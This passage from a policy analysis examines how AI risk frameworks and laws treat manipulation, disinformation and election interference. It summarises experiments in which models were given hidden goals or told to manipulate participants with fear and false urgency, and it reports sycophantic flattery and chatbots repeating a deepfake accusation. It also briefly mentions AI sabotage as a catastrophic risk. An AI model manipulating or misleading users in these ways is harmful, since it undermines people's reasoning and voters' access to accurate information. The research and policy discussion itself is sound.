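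Small harms could together make a catastrophe much more likely. Suppose a country can survive a disputed election as long as at least one of three institutions does its job: the courts, the press or the electoral authority. If each fails independently one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Now suppose that years of fabricated evidence and automated harassment, with no single incident doing much damage, raise each failure rate to three in ten. All three then fail together 27 times in a thousand, so the risk of collapse is 27 times as high.

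A law that counts casualties from single incidents might cover the riot at the end, but it would not cover the years of damage that made the riot so dangerous. Kasirzadeh's argument is therefore a good objection to the single-incident condition in SB 53, which excludes gradual harms however large they become.

The argument is a less useful guide to what should be on the list. Almost any harm could contribute to a collapse, and nobody knows how much a given amount of biased hiring weakens a country's institutions. The failure rates above are invented, and no test of a single model could measure the real ones, because the damage comes from many models, companies and political events together. The argument mostly supports watching for harm across society after release, and it gives a developer little help in deciding whether to release a particular model.

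Still, developers already accept similar reasoning for other risks. Anthropic counts sabotage by an AI system as a catastrophic risk if it would lead to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", even if nobody is hurt at the time. If a company counts a misaligned model's step towards disaster, it needs a reason to ignore such a step by users who undermine a country's elections. The best available reason is that testers have some idea of how to look for sabotage, but being easier to measure doesn't make sabotage more severe.

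The case for testing for hiring bias does not depend on whether discrimination could lead to a country's collapse. A woman who loses a job because of her name has been wronged either way. Advocates who present discrimination as a slow-moving catastrophe may get it onto a list of severe harms, but they then have to prove a much more speculative claim.

### Narrower remits for public bodies

Governments have also moved towards the shorter list. When the UK set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it planned to evaluate models for effects on society such as biased outputs. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

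Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change. If he was right, the announcement mostly made an existing priority official. The institute has since continued to study political persuasion. But its public remit still affects what others can expect from it. If one of the best-funded members of the international network of AI institutes doesn't work on bias, the network will probably produce fewer ways to test for it, and signatories of the EU Code will find it easier to say that no good tests exist.

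The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 countries, narrowed its scope differently. The first full edition, in January 2025, had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second, in February 2026, drops those sections and concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It still covers manipulation, effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy, all of which can occur without causing deaths. The report selects risks mainly by their connection to advanced capabilities, which is closer to the AI Act's approach than to California's.

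The change weakens CDT's complaint, based partly on the 2025 edition, that the EU Code's drafters departed from international opinion. A critic could still use the 2026 edition to make that argument about jobs, but would find much less support in it on privacy or discrimination.

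## Manipulation and disinformation

Developers that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must assess the risk of harmful manipulation from any model with systemic risk. California and New York leave manipulation out of their definitions of catastrophic risk. OpenAI and Google disagree about whether developers should test for it before releasing a model.

### Persuasion, manipulation, disinformation and error

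Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and it works only if they hold up when the listener examines them. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a model that supplies facts for a healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push someone into a decision that damages their health.

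Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive people. False content spread without that intent is misinformation. A model's own false statements, or hallucinations, are usually misinformation because nobody intended to deceive.

A manipulator can use nothing but true statements, and disinformation can fail to persuade anybody. Most cases are easy to sort, but each pair of notions has a border:

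| Pair | Borderline example | Why it is hard to classify |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and manipulation | A chatbot recommends a pension fund by listing only the true facts in its favour | Every fact is accurate, but the selection misleads |
| Persuasion and disinformation | A campaign leaflet quotes a real crime figure from ten years ago without the date | The figure is true, but the campaign wants readers to draw a false conclusion |
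| Persuasion and a model's false statements | A model told to argue with as many facts as possible gets several of them wrong | Nobody asked for falsehoods, but the instruction made them more likely |
| Manipulation and disinformation | A bot poses as a local nurse and gives accurate figures on hospital waiting times | The figures are true, and the lie is about who is speaking |
| Manipulation and a model's false statements | A chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief because its training rewarded answers that users liked | Flattery exploits a bias, but nobody set out to deceive |
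| Disinformation and a model's false statements | A chatbot gives the wrong voting hours, and a campaigner who knows better shares the screenshot | The error was innocent until the campaigner passed it on |

These distinctions matter for testing. Checking the transcript for false statements would not catch the pension chatbot, and measuring only whether people changed their minds would not separate honest arguments from manipulative ones.

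### What the Code's definition leaves out

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) defines harmful manipulation as risks from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and it can work through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The *Code* emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

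This definition would clearly cover a foreign government using chatbots to push a million voters towards one party without revealing its role. It would also cover someone using a model to deceive a single central banker before a decision on interest rates. It wouldn't cover tricking one pensioner out of her savings, though it would probably cover a campaign against a million pensioners.

The definition poorly fits cheap false content that isn't meant to persuade anyone in particular. Suppose a website owner generates 50,000 local news stories, knowing they are false, to earn money from advertisements. The owner doesn't care what readers believe, as long as they click. This is disinformation, but it has no target and is hard to call strategic. The harm comes from volume, because the stories fill search results and may lead readers to doubt genuine reports too. The Code's first draft would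 have covered this case, since it included large-scale disinformation and loss of trust in the media.

If the owner instead wanted voters to give up on knowing what is true, the case for including it would be stronger, because there would be a strategy and the distorted belief would be about whom to trust. But a developer would struggle to test for this, because trust declines over years and across many sources.

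The definition of harmful manipulation probably also excludes honest errors. The Code's glossary defines deception as behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others", without mentioning intent. A model that gave a million people the same wrong answer might meet that description, but the word "strategic" in the definition of harmful manipulation seems to exclude it.

A developer must still consider false content when it searches for further risks. The AI Office includes it among the examples to draw on, and lists a tendency to hallucinate or produce misinformation among the possible sources of systemic risk. But the developer can reply that small, free models can also write junk news, so the harm isn't specific to advanced capabilities. This is also the best reason for keeping such content off the compulsory list, since people could still produce it if a frontier model were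 held back.

EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) calls the Code's wording "abstract" and asks for named threats, such as synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. The complaint is fair, because nobody can test for "strategic distortion" without first choosing a scenario, and the Code leaves that choice to the developer.

### How researchers measure manipulation

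Automated benchmarks are the cheapest way to test models for manipulation. According to Akbulut and colleagues, DarkBench tests for manipulative design patterns such as flattery and tricks for keeping users in a conversation. Another benchmark, PersuSafety, checks whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks. Some benchmarks use a second model to play the user. A developer can run all of these on every new model, but they only record what the model writes, so they can't show whether a real person would have changed their mind.

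Researchers run experiments to find that out. They ask people to rate their opinion on a scale, have them talk to a model, and ask again. They then compare the change with the change in a control group that had no such conversation. Some also ask participants to sign a petition or give up money, since telling a researcher that you have changed your mind requires no sacrifice.

Experimenters can also count the manipulative tactics in the transcripts to measure propensity, or how often a model tries to manipulate. The changes in belief and behaviour measure efficacy, or how often it succeeds. Akbulut and colleagues consider both important because they think an attempt to undermine someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails.

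### Google DeepMind's study

At Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues ran the most thorough manipulation test by a single developer, on the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. Their nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India and covered public policy, finance and health.

Each participant first gave an opinion from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments, for example, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one, both invented for the study. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

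- People in the control group turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side.
- A second group talked to the model for at least five turns. The model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions not to deceive or make things up.
- The third group talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

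The control group read cards that were also one-sided, so the experiments compare a biased conversation with biased reading. The effects would probably have been larger against a group that read nothing.

Akbulut and colleagues report most results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. In finance, 502 people initially favoured the fund that the manipulative model argued against, and 327 of them switched. The odds of switching were 327 to 175, or 1.87. In the control group, which read cards instead, 153 of 435 switched, so the odds were 153 to 282, or 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44, but the share of people who switched was less than twice as high with the model. Out of every 1,000 people, 651 would switch after talking to the model and 352 after reading the cards, so the model would persuade 299 more.

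The same calculation for the other groups gives these approximate numbers of people per 1,000 who switched sides:

| Topic | One-sided cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 350 | 620 | 650 |
| Public policy | 310 | 460 | 490 |
| Health | 460 | 410 | 550 |

The model did worst on health, where participants chose between invented food supplements. Without instructions to manipulate, it did no better there than the cards. This may be partly because the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were unusually convincing, and partly because participants found the model repetitive and unhelpful on the subject.

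Behaviour changed less than opinion. In finance, 62% of people who had talked to the manipulative model staked a small bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who had read cards. On public policy, both versions of the model persuaded more people to sign a petition, but neither had a clear effect on donations. On health, neither version measurably affected behaviour.

Results also differed significantly between India and the other two countries, Britain and America, in nearly every comparison. Indian participants were more likely to act on health and policy topics, though fewer became more certain of their opinions. A developer that tests only in Britain and America could therefore draw conclusions that are wrong for much of the world.

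#### Trying and succeeding

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it had instructions to manipulate, and 8.8% when it didn't. Yet the model was about equally good at changing minds with and without those instructions. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were slightly less likely to end in a change of opinion, while those in which the model disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on institutions were more likely to.

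This doesn't show that guilt is an ineffective tactic, because the model may have tried it mainly on people who were already resisting. The counts are also uncertain, because a language model did the counting, and it was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on harder ones.

The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations. In health, the model told to manipulate got far more people to switch than the one without those instructions, and in finance it was better at strengthening opinions that people already held. So the frequency of manipulation isn't a reliable guide to its success, but telling a model to manipulate can make a difference.

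Counting manipulative tactics can't replace a developer's experiments with people. Simulated users are also a poor substitute for real ones. When a language model played the participant, the share of replies with manipulative tactics rose to 64.5% with instructions to manipulate and 22.3% without them, more than double the rates with real people.

#### What the study can't detect

Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of mind, including those caused by a good argument. For example, someone who moved money to the safe fund after a sensible explanation of risk would count as a success for the model. The version told not to deceive anyone did almost as well as the manipulative one on two of the three topics, so much of what the study measured may have been ordinary persuasion.

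They also tested only one-to-one conversations in which the model itself does the manipulating. They didn't test how useful the model would be to someone producing material for an influence campaign, such as articles for fake news sites.

### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied which features of a model make it most persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Several of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, participants talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, while a control group had no persuasive conversation.

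The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people's average agreement with a statement by 11.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This result is in a different unit from the numbers per 1,000 above. An average of 12 points could mean that everyone moved 12 points, or that a quarter of participants moved 48 and the rest didn't move.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
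|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | +3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion, in open models | +2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence instead of just "be persuasive" | +2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 |

The Code lists personalised targeting as one of the main routes to manipulation, but the small effect of personal information gives some reason to doubt this. Other researchers have found larger effects when a model adapts its message to someone's psychological profile, so the question isn't settled. Still, the small effect suggests that a developer that tested only for personalised persuasion would miss most of the danger.

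At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Larger models do persuade better, other things being equal, but someone with modest resources can make up the difference.

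#### The trade-off with accuracy

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points, but claims tended to be less accurate when a model made more of them. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model optimised in every way they tested would shift people's views by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be false.

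The falsehoods look more like a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it. When the team told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but wasn't any more persuasive. The falsehoods still matter, because a political campaign could ask a model only for facts and evidence and end up spreading thousands of false claims without intending to deceive anyone. That would be misinformation under the usual definitions, and it's unclear whether it would count as manipulation.

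#### Against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people, including champion debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000, but the models beat them by 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader.

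The models' advantage over the debaters came from speed and volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. After the debaters had received extra coaching, the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, and the advantage disappeared.

In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. After talking to a model, they gave 15p more on average than after talking to a professional fundraiser. So the models' advantage extends beyond survey answers to actual donations, although giving a small sum to a children's charity is very different from acting against one's own interests.

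At a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and brought it back

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion along with cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. Under the framework, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" on any of them after safeguards. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework.

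OpenAI's two reasons in the new version were that many of the problems need solutions at a "systemic or societal level" and that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for risks to track. It didn't say which of its five criteria persuasion failed, but the most likely is severity, since OpenAI set such a high threshold for it.

The later experiments give mixed support for the decision. Researchers can clearly measure persuasion, but OpenAI wants tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and nobody has those for persuasion. Campaigns could already hire skilled persuaders in 2021, the framework's baseline year, but they couldn't hire a million of them for the price of some computing time. OpenAI considers such differences in scale and cost when it judges whether a risk is new. Most changes of opinion fade within months, but the harm is harder to repair if they have already changed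 the result of an election.

OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion is therefore defensible on its own criteria. It stopped tracking nuclear capabilities at the same time, but made them a "research category", the framework's label for risks that don't meet the criteria but need more work. It is less clear why OpenAI didn't do the same for persuasion. The company commits to developing threat models and better tests for research categories, but promised only to keep studying persuasion.

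OpenAI relies on rules and monitoring in place of the tracked category. It bans using its products for political campaigning and lobbying. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits manipulating political views. The company also looks for influence operations among its users and supports technical standards for labelling where content comes from.

#### Objections to relying on monitoring

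Monitoring begins after release, so it can't inform the decision to release a model. It also can't measure persuasion directly, because OpenAI can see that a user talked about immigration for an hour but can't see how they later voted.

Akbulut and colleagues argue for testing before release because developers can reliably observe a model's behaviour at that stage. Another reason comes from the 2026 experiments with expert humans, in which participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was giving them false information. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if audiences can't filter out falsehoods, accuracy depends mostly on the people who build and deploy the models.

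They also warn that AI companies could gain political power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company that sets and enforces its own rules on persuasion makes this kind of decision, and outsiders have few ways to check it.

OpenAI is right that an influence operation, such as the fake news sites, depends on fake accounts, coordination and distribution, none of which shows up in a test of the model. That is a good reason to monitor for these operations, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests. OpenAI also monitors its service for hackers, and it doesn't treat that as a substitute for cyber evaluations.

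#### The 2026 framework for regulators

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers manipulation again. Its definition is more concrete than the Code's because it names influence operations and election interference.

The framework describes three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but has only a short paragraph on manipulation. That paragraph calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory" because the field is new, and repeats that monitoring may be more suitable than tests before release. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is still developing a way to do this for manipulation. The public document therefore sets no level of manipulative ability that would delay a release.

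This seems to fall short of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which requires evaluations and measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks, though the full version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more detail. The field's newness is a weak excuse because OpenAI made persuasion a tracked category in December 2023. Also, two months before OpenAI published the new framework, Google DeepMind released the materials for its own experiments for other developers to use.

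### Google DeepMind's capability level

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. According to Flynn and colleagues, a model reaches this level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. A company representative told Axios that DeepMind had developed new evaluations for this risk (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

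The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Google sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level so that it knows when a model is getting close. If a model reaches the critical level, Google must prepare a safety case before releasing it widely. A safety case is a detailed argument that the company's safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

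| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Google's Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover manipulation? | No, since April 2025 | Yes | Yes, since September 2025 |
| Threshold | None | None described | One critical level, defined in words |
| Main method | Usage rules and monitoring | Monitoring after release | Assessment before release, then monitoring |
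| Can a result delay a release? | No | Not under the published text | Yes |

Google's approach is formally stricter but leaves the company a lot of discretion. King also calls the capability level "exploratory", and the published definition doesn't quantify a "substantial" change in beliefs. Google's lower "tracked" levels don't cover manipulation, so there is no formal category for a model whose ability to manipulate is worrying but not yet critical.

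Google could also justify releasing a highly manipulative model on schedule by pointing to other public models. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what those models can do. If similarly capable models are available with few safeguards, it may conclude that its own adds little risk. Google could cite results like those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who made a small downloadable model as persuasive as a leading commercial one.

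### From a laboratory effect to a threshold

Developers could fill these gaps with a number, such as 150 extra people persuaded per 1,000 or a shift of 15 points. The experiments provide many possible numbers but no good way to choose between them.

One reason is that the effect depends on the comparison. The models in the 2026 experiments moved people about 13 points more than a conversation about something else did, and 4.6 points more than champion debaters did. When the models had to write at human speed, they moved people no more than coached debaters did. The relevant comparison depends on whether the AI replaces a skilled campaigner, a slower chatbot or no persuasion at all.

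Reach can also matter far more than persuasiveness. In DeepMind's policy experiments, the model without instructions to manipulate switched about 142 more opponents per 1,000 than the cards did. Suppose ten million people oppose a policy and one in a thousand of them discusses it with this model. The model would then switch 1,420 more people than the cards would. Now suppose a model half as persuasive comes with a popular messaging app, and one opponent in twenty discusses the policy with it. That model would switch 35,500 more people than the cards would, or 25 times as many. A threshold based on persuasiveness in the experiment could therefore flag the first model and miss the second.

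Nobody knows what the share would be under ordinary conditions. The researchers paid their participants, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average in the 2025 experiments and typically 14 in the 2026 ones. Most people don't discuss housing policy for that long. Experiments on voters during real campaigns come closer to ordinary conditions, but they also depend on people who agree to take part.

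The persuasive effect also fades, so it is more useful for influencing a vote tomorrow than for changing a country's opinions for good. Nearly all of the effect remains the next day, but only about a seventh may remain after ten months unless the persuader can keep people talking.

A change of mind also isn't a harm in itself. If a model persuades 300 people in 1,000 to move their savings, the result could be good or bad for them, and an ethics board won't let researchers find out by causing anyone serious losses. In the biology trials, the link between the test and the harm is also uncertain, but the direction is clear because almost everyone agrees that the final step, a working virus in the hands of an attacker, would be terrible.

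A developer could avoid some of these difficulties by setting a threshold for taking precautions instead of one for catastrophe. If a new model is much more persuasive than the last one, the developer might have decided in advance to watch political conversations more closely or limit how fast and how much the model writes in them. The 2026 experiments suggest that such limits could work, although they would also make the model less useful to people who want a detailed answer.

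A company could choose the more ambitious standard of whether a model is more persuasive than expert humans, but models already on sale from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have passed it. Either the standard is too low to signal severe harm, or these companies have released models they should have held back, and no laboratory result can settle which is true.

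## Election interference

Manipulation is only one way AI could affect an election. Election interference is an outcome in which improper influence changes who votes, how they vote or whether people accept the result. Ordinary campaigning also changes votes, so deception, concealment or an attempt to stop people from voting is usually what makes influence improper.

### Five possible causes

A campaign or a foreign government could use chatbots to persuade voters one at a time. More advanced models are more persuasive, so this form of interference depends partly on capability, and the Code's compulsory assessment of harmful manipulation can detect it. It also depends on how many voters talk to the chatbots.

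A chatbot could mistakenly give people the wrong polling date or postal vote deadline. The damage depends mainly on how many people see the error, so rules for widely used services fit this problem better than rules for advanced models.

Impersonation is mostly a misuse risk. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecoms, fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million. Cloning the voice took only a cheap commercial tool, so testing frontier models would not have prevented the call. Disclosure laws and penalties are more suitable, but according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 21 US states don't restrict AI in campaign material at all, and many of the others do so only in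 the last 60 or 90 days before a vote.

Flooding a debate with fake accounts is misuse as well. Platforms are best placed to notice when 500 accounts post the same message at the same time. Model capability has started to matter too, because a model that can run the accounts by itself can do the work of an office full of people.

The last cause doesn't require a bad actor. A popular assistant might describe one party's policies slightly more warmly than the other's. No single answer would look alarming, and the effect would come entirely from the number of people using the assistant. The Code's definition of manipulation probably wouldn't cover this, because nobody planned it.

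| Cause | Depends mainly on | Rule most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading voters in conversation | Capability and reach | The Code's assessment of harmful manipulation |
| Wrong information about how to vote | Reach, or misuse if deliberate | The Digital Services Act, or election law if deliberate |
| Impersonating candidates | Misuse | Disclosure laws and penalties for the people responsible |
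| Flooding debate with fake accounts | Misuse, and increasingly capability | Platform rules, plus tests of whether a model can run a campaign |
| A popular assistant that leans one way | Reach | The Digital Services Act, if it covers the assistant |

### Experiments during real campaigns

The best-known evidence on persuasion comes from experiments that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. They randomly assigned people to chat with a model that supported one candidate or the other, and measured how their opinions changed. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American version, in which each conversation lasted three rounds. The model had instructions to stay polite and factual and to tailor its arguments to the person's stated preferences. 404 Media reported that it also tried to raise turnout among its candidate's supporters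 and lower it among opponents.

| Election | Participants | Shift among opponents, on a 100-point scale | Reported a changed voting intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | More than 2,300 | 1.5 to 3.9 points | About 1 in 25 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points | About 1 in 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points | About 1 in 10 |

The samples and shifts come from Waldron (2026), *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, and the last column comes from remarks by David Rand, a senior author, in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris model shifted US voters more (3.9 points against 1.5), but Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the pro-Trump model did. The rough size of the effect is therefore more reliable than the ranking of the two models.

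Canadians and Poles probably moved further than Americans because fewer of them had made up their minds. Most Americans had held an opinion of Donald Trump for years. The shift also reached double digits in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject on which few people have fixed views.

About a third of the American effect remained a month later. The American shifts were larger than those from political advertising, which Vargiu and Nai estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. But as Nature Asia (2025) points out, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. They had also agreed to talk to it, and Rand calls getting voters to engage with a bot in the first place "a high bar to clear".

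The comparison with advertising in *Nature* relies on older studies of adverts. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared the two directly by assigning some people to talk to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others to watch a campaign advert of 30 to 60 seconds. Across three policy issues, it found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. This design is better for deciding whether chatbots persuade more than adverts, although the study tested issues rather than candidates and used a model that is now old. Adverts can also reach voters who would not take part in a conversation with a chatbot.

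The UK AI Security Institute compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot to people who used an ordinary web search. Both groups ended up believing more true statements and fewer false ones, to the same extent, even when the chatbot was told to be persuasive. However, Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, models supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, despite instructions to be factual.

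Changed opinions also matter only if people act on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) covers 14,779 British adults and reports sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing a real petition with a name and email address, though signing a petition is much easier than voting for a different party.

### Deepfakes in the elections of 2024

The Alan Turing Institute in London found only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the 2024 British general election, and only 11 across that year's French and European Parliament elections. Experts had warned that 2024 would be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026).

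Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined all 78 cases of AI use in a database that *Wired* compiled from elections around the world. In half of them, nobody intended to deceive. For example, Venezuelan journalists used AI-generated newsreaders to avoid reprisals from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that people could have made the deceptive content in the other half cheaply without AI, by hiring an impersonator or editing a photograph.

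These counts are good evidence against the idea that deepfakes swamped the 2024 elections. They are weaker evidence about influence, because one fake seen by a million undecided voters matters more than fifty that nobody believes. They also include only what journalists and researchers found, so they miss private conversations with chatbots.

### Romania's annulled vote

On 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, two days before the run-off. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate, had come first with 23%, although most polls had put him in single digits and he had declared no campaign spending.

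Declassified intelligence documents described paid influencers, cyberattacks on election systems, and about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became highly active in the two weeks before the vote. The court's ruling cited the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, but it didn't identify any AI-generated video or message that had changed votes. The term "artificial intelligence" could equally refer to TikTok's recommendation algorithm or to a language model.

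A Romanian court cancelled an election over suspected online manipulation, but the case is weak evidence about generative AI. It is also unclear who was responsible for the campaign. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that money from a rival party, the National Liberals, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that helped Georgescu. Coordinated accounts and hidden payments are problems for platforms and campaign finance law, and the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act.

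### The American midterms of November 2026

#### Spending and incidents

Campaigns and political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That implies spending of only about $60,000 in 2024, a figure that may be low partly because few people were looking for such adverts then. About 90% of the adverts came from groups affiliated with the Republicans.

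The Wesleyan Media Project counted 164 adverts that used AI up to early September, 69% of which had no disclaimer about AI (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The project calls this count an underestimate because nobody can reliably tell whether an advert used AI.

Republicans lost badly, and Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concluded that the adverts had failed. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. These results show that AI adverts don't guarantee victory, but they don't rule out a smaller effect, since Talarico might have won by more without the fakes.

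He was also the target of the most worrying incident. On 20 October, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused him of misconduct, and more than 850,000 people saw it within a day. Researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a group linked to Russia. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. No reliable source had yet rebutted the claim, so the chatbots had little else to draw on.

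OpenAI reported another operation that month. Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Some outlets published them. Nobody has measured whether either operation changed a vote.

#### Measured accuracy

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six chatbots in June on questions about voting in ten states. In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were accurate but left out something a voter would need, such as a deadline. The remaining answers, about 12%, were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

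In Spanish, the overall figure fell to 55%, and every model did worse than in English. The team deliberately made the test hard by favouring states that had recently changed their rules. It asked each question only once.

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Kevin Greene of Princeton found most answers about the time, place and manner of voting were accurate 92–95% of the time. If incomplete answers count as accurate, the figure from de la Fuente and colleagues rises to about 88%, which is closer to Greene's result.

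Only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information on the election, but that is more than 20 million people. If each of them asked one question about how to vote, a 5% error rate would produce about a million wrong answers, though many people would see the correct information elsewhere.

Chatbots handled outright falsehoods better. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions about rigged machines or voting by non-citizens, no model endorsed the false claim more than 4% of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found much the same with 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives, but advised more caution with some AI summaries on search pages. Old, widely debunked claims are easier for chatbots to handle than new material such as the Talarico video, which did its damage when it was only a few hours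 old.

### What developers test before elections

#### Voting information

OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on Democracy Works, a non-profit, for voting information, according to *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026). Anthropic also tested whether its models search the web when given prompts about the midterms. Across more than 600 prompts, Opus 4.7 searched for 92% and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

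A model that searches the web can still give wrong or incomplete answers. Sonnet 4.6 nearly always searched in Anthropic's test, but it gave accurate and complete answers to only 64% of the English questions from de la Fuente and colleagues, who also had web search turned on. The two tests used different questions, but the gap is large enough that search rate seems the wrong thing to measure.

#### Political even-handedness

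Anthropic tests for political bias with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposing sides, such as essays for and against a policy. Another model then grades whether both answers show the same depth and engagement, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced the method and applied it to competitors' models as well as Claude. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

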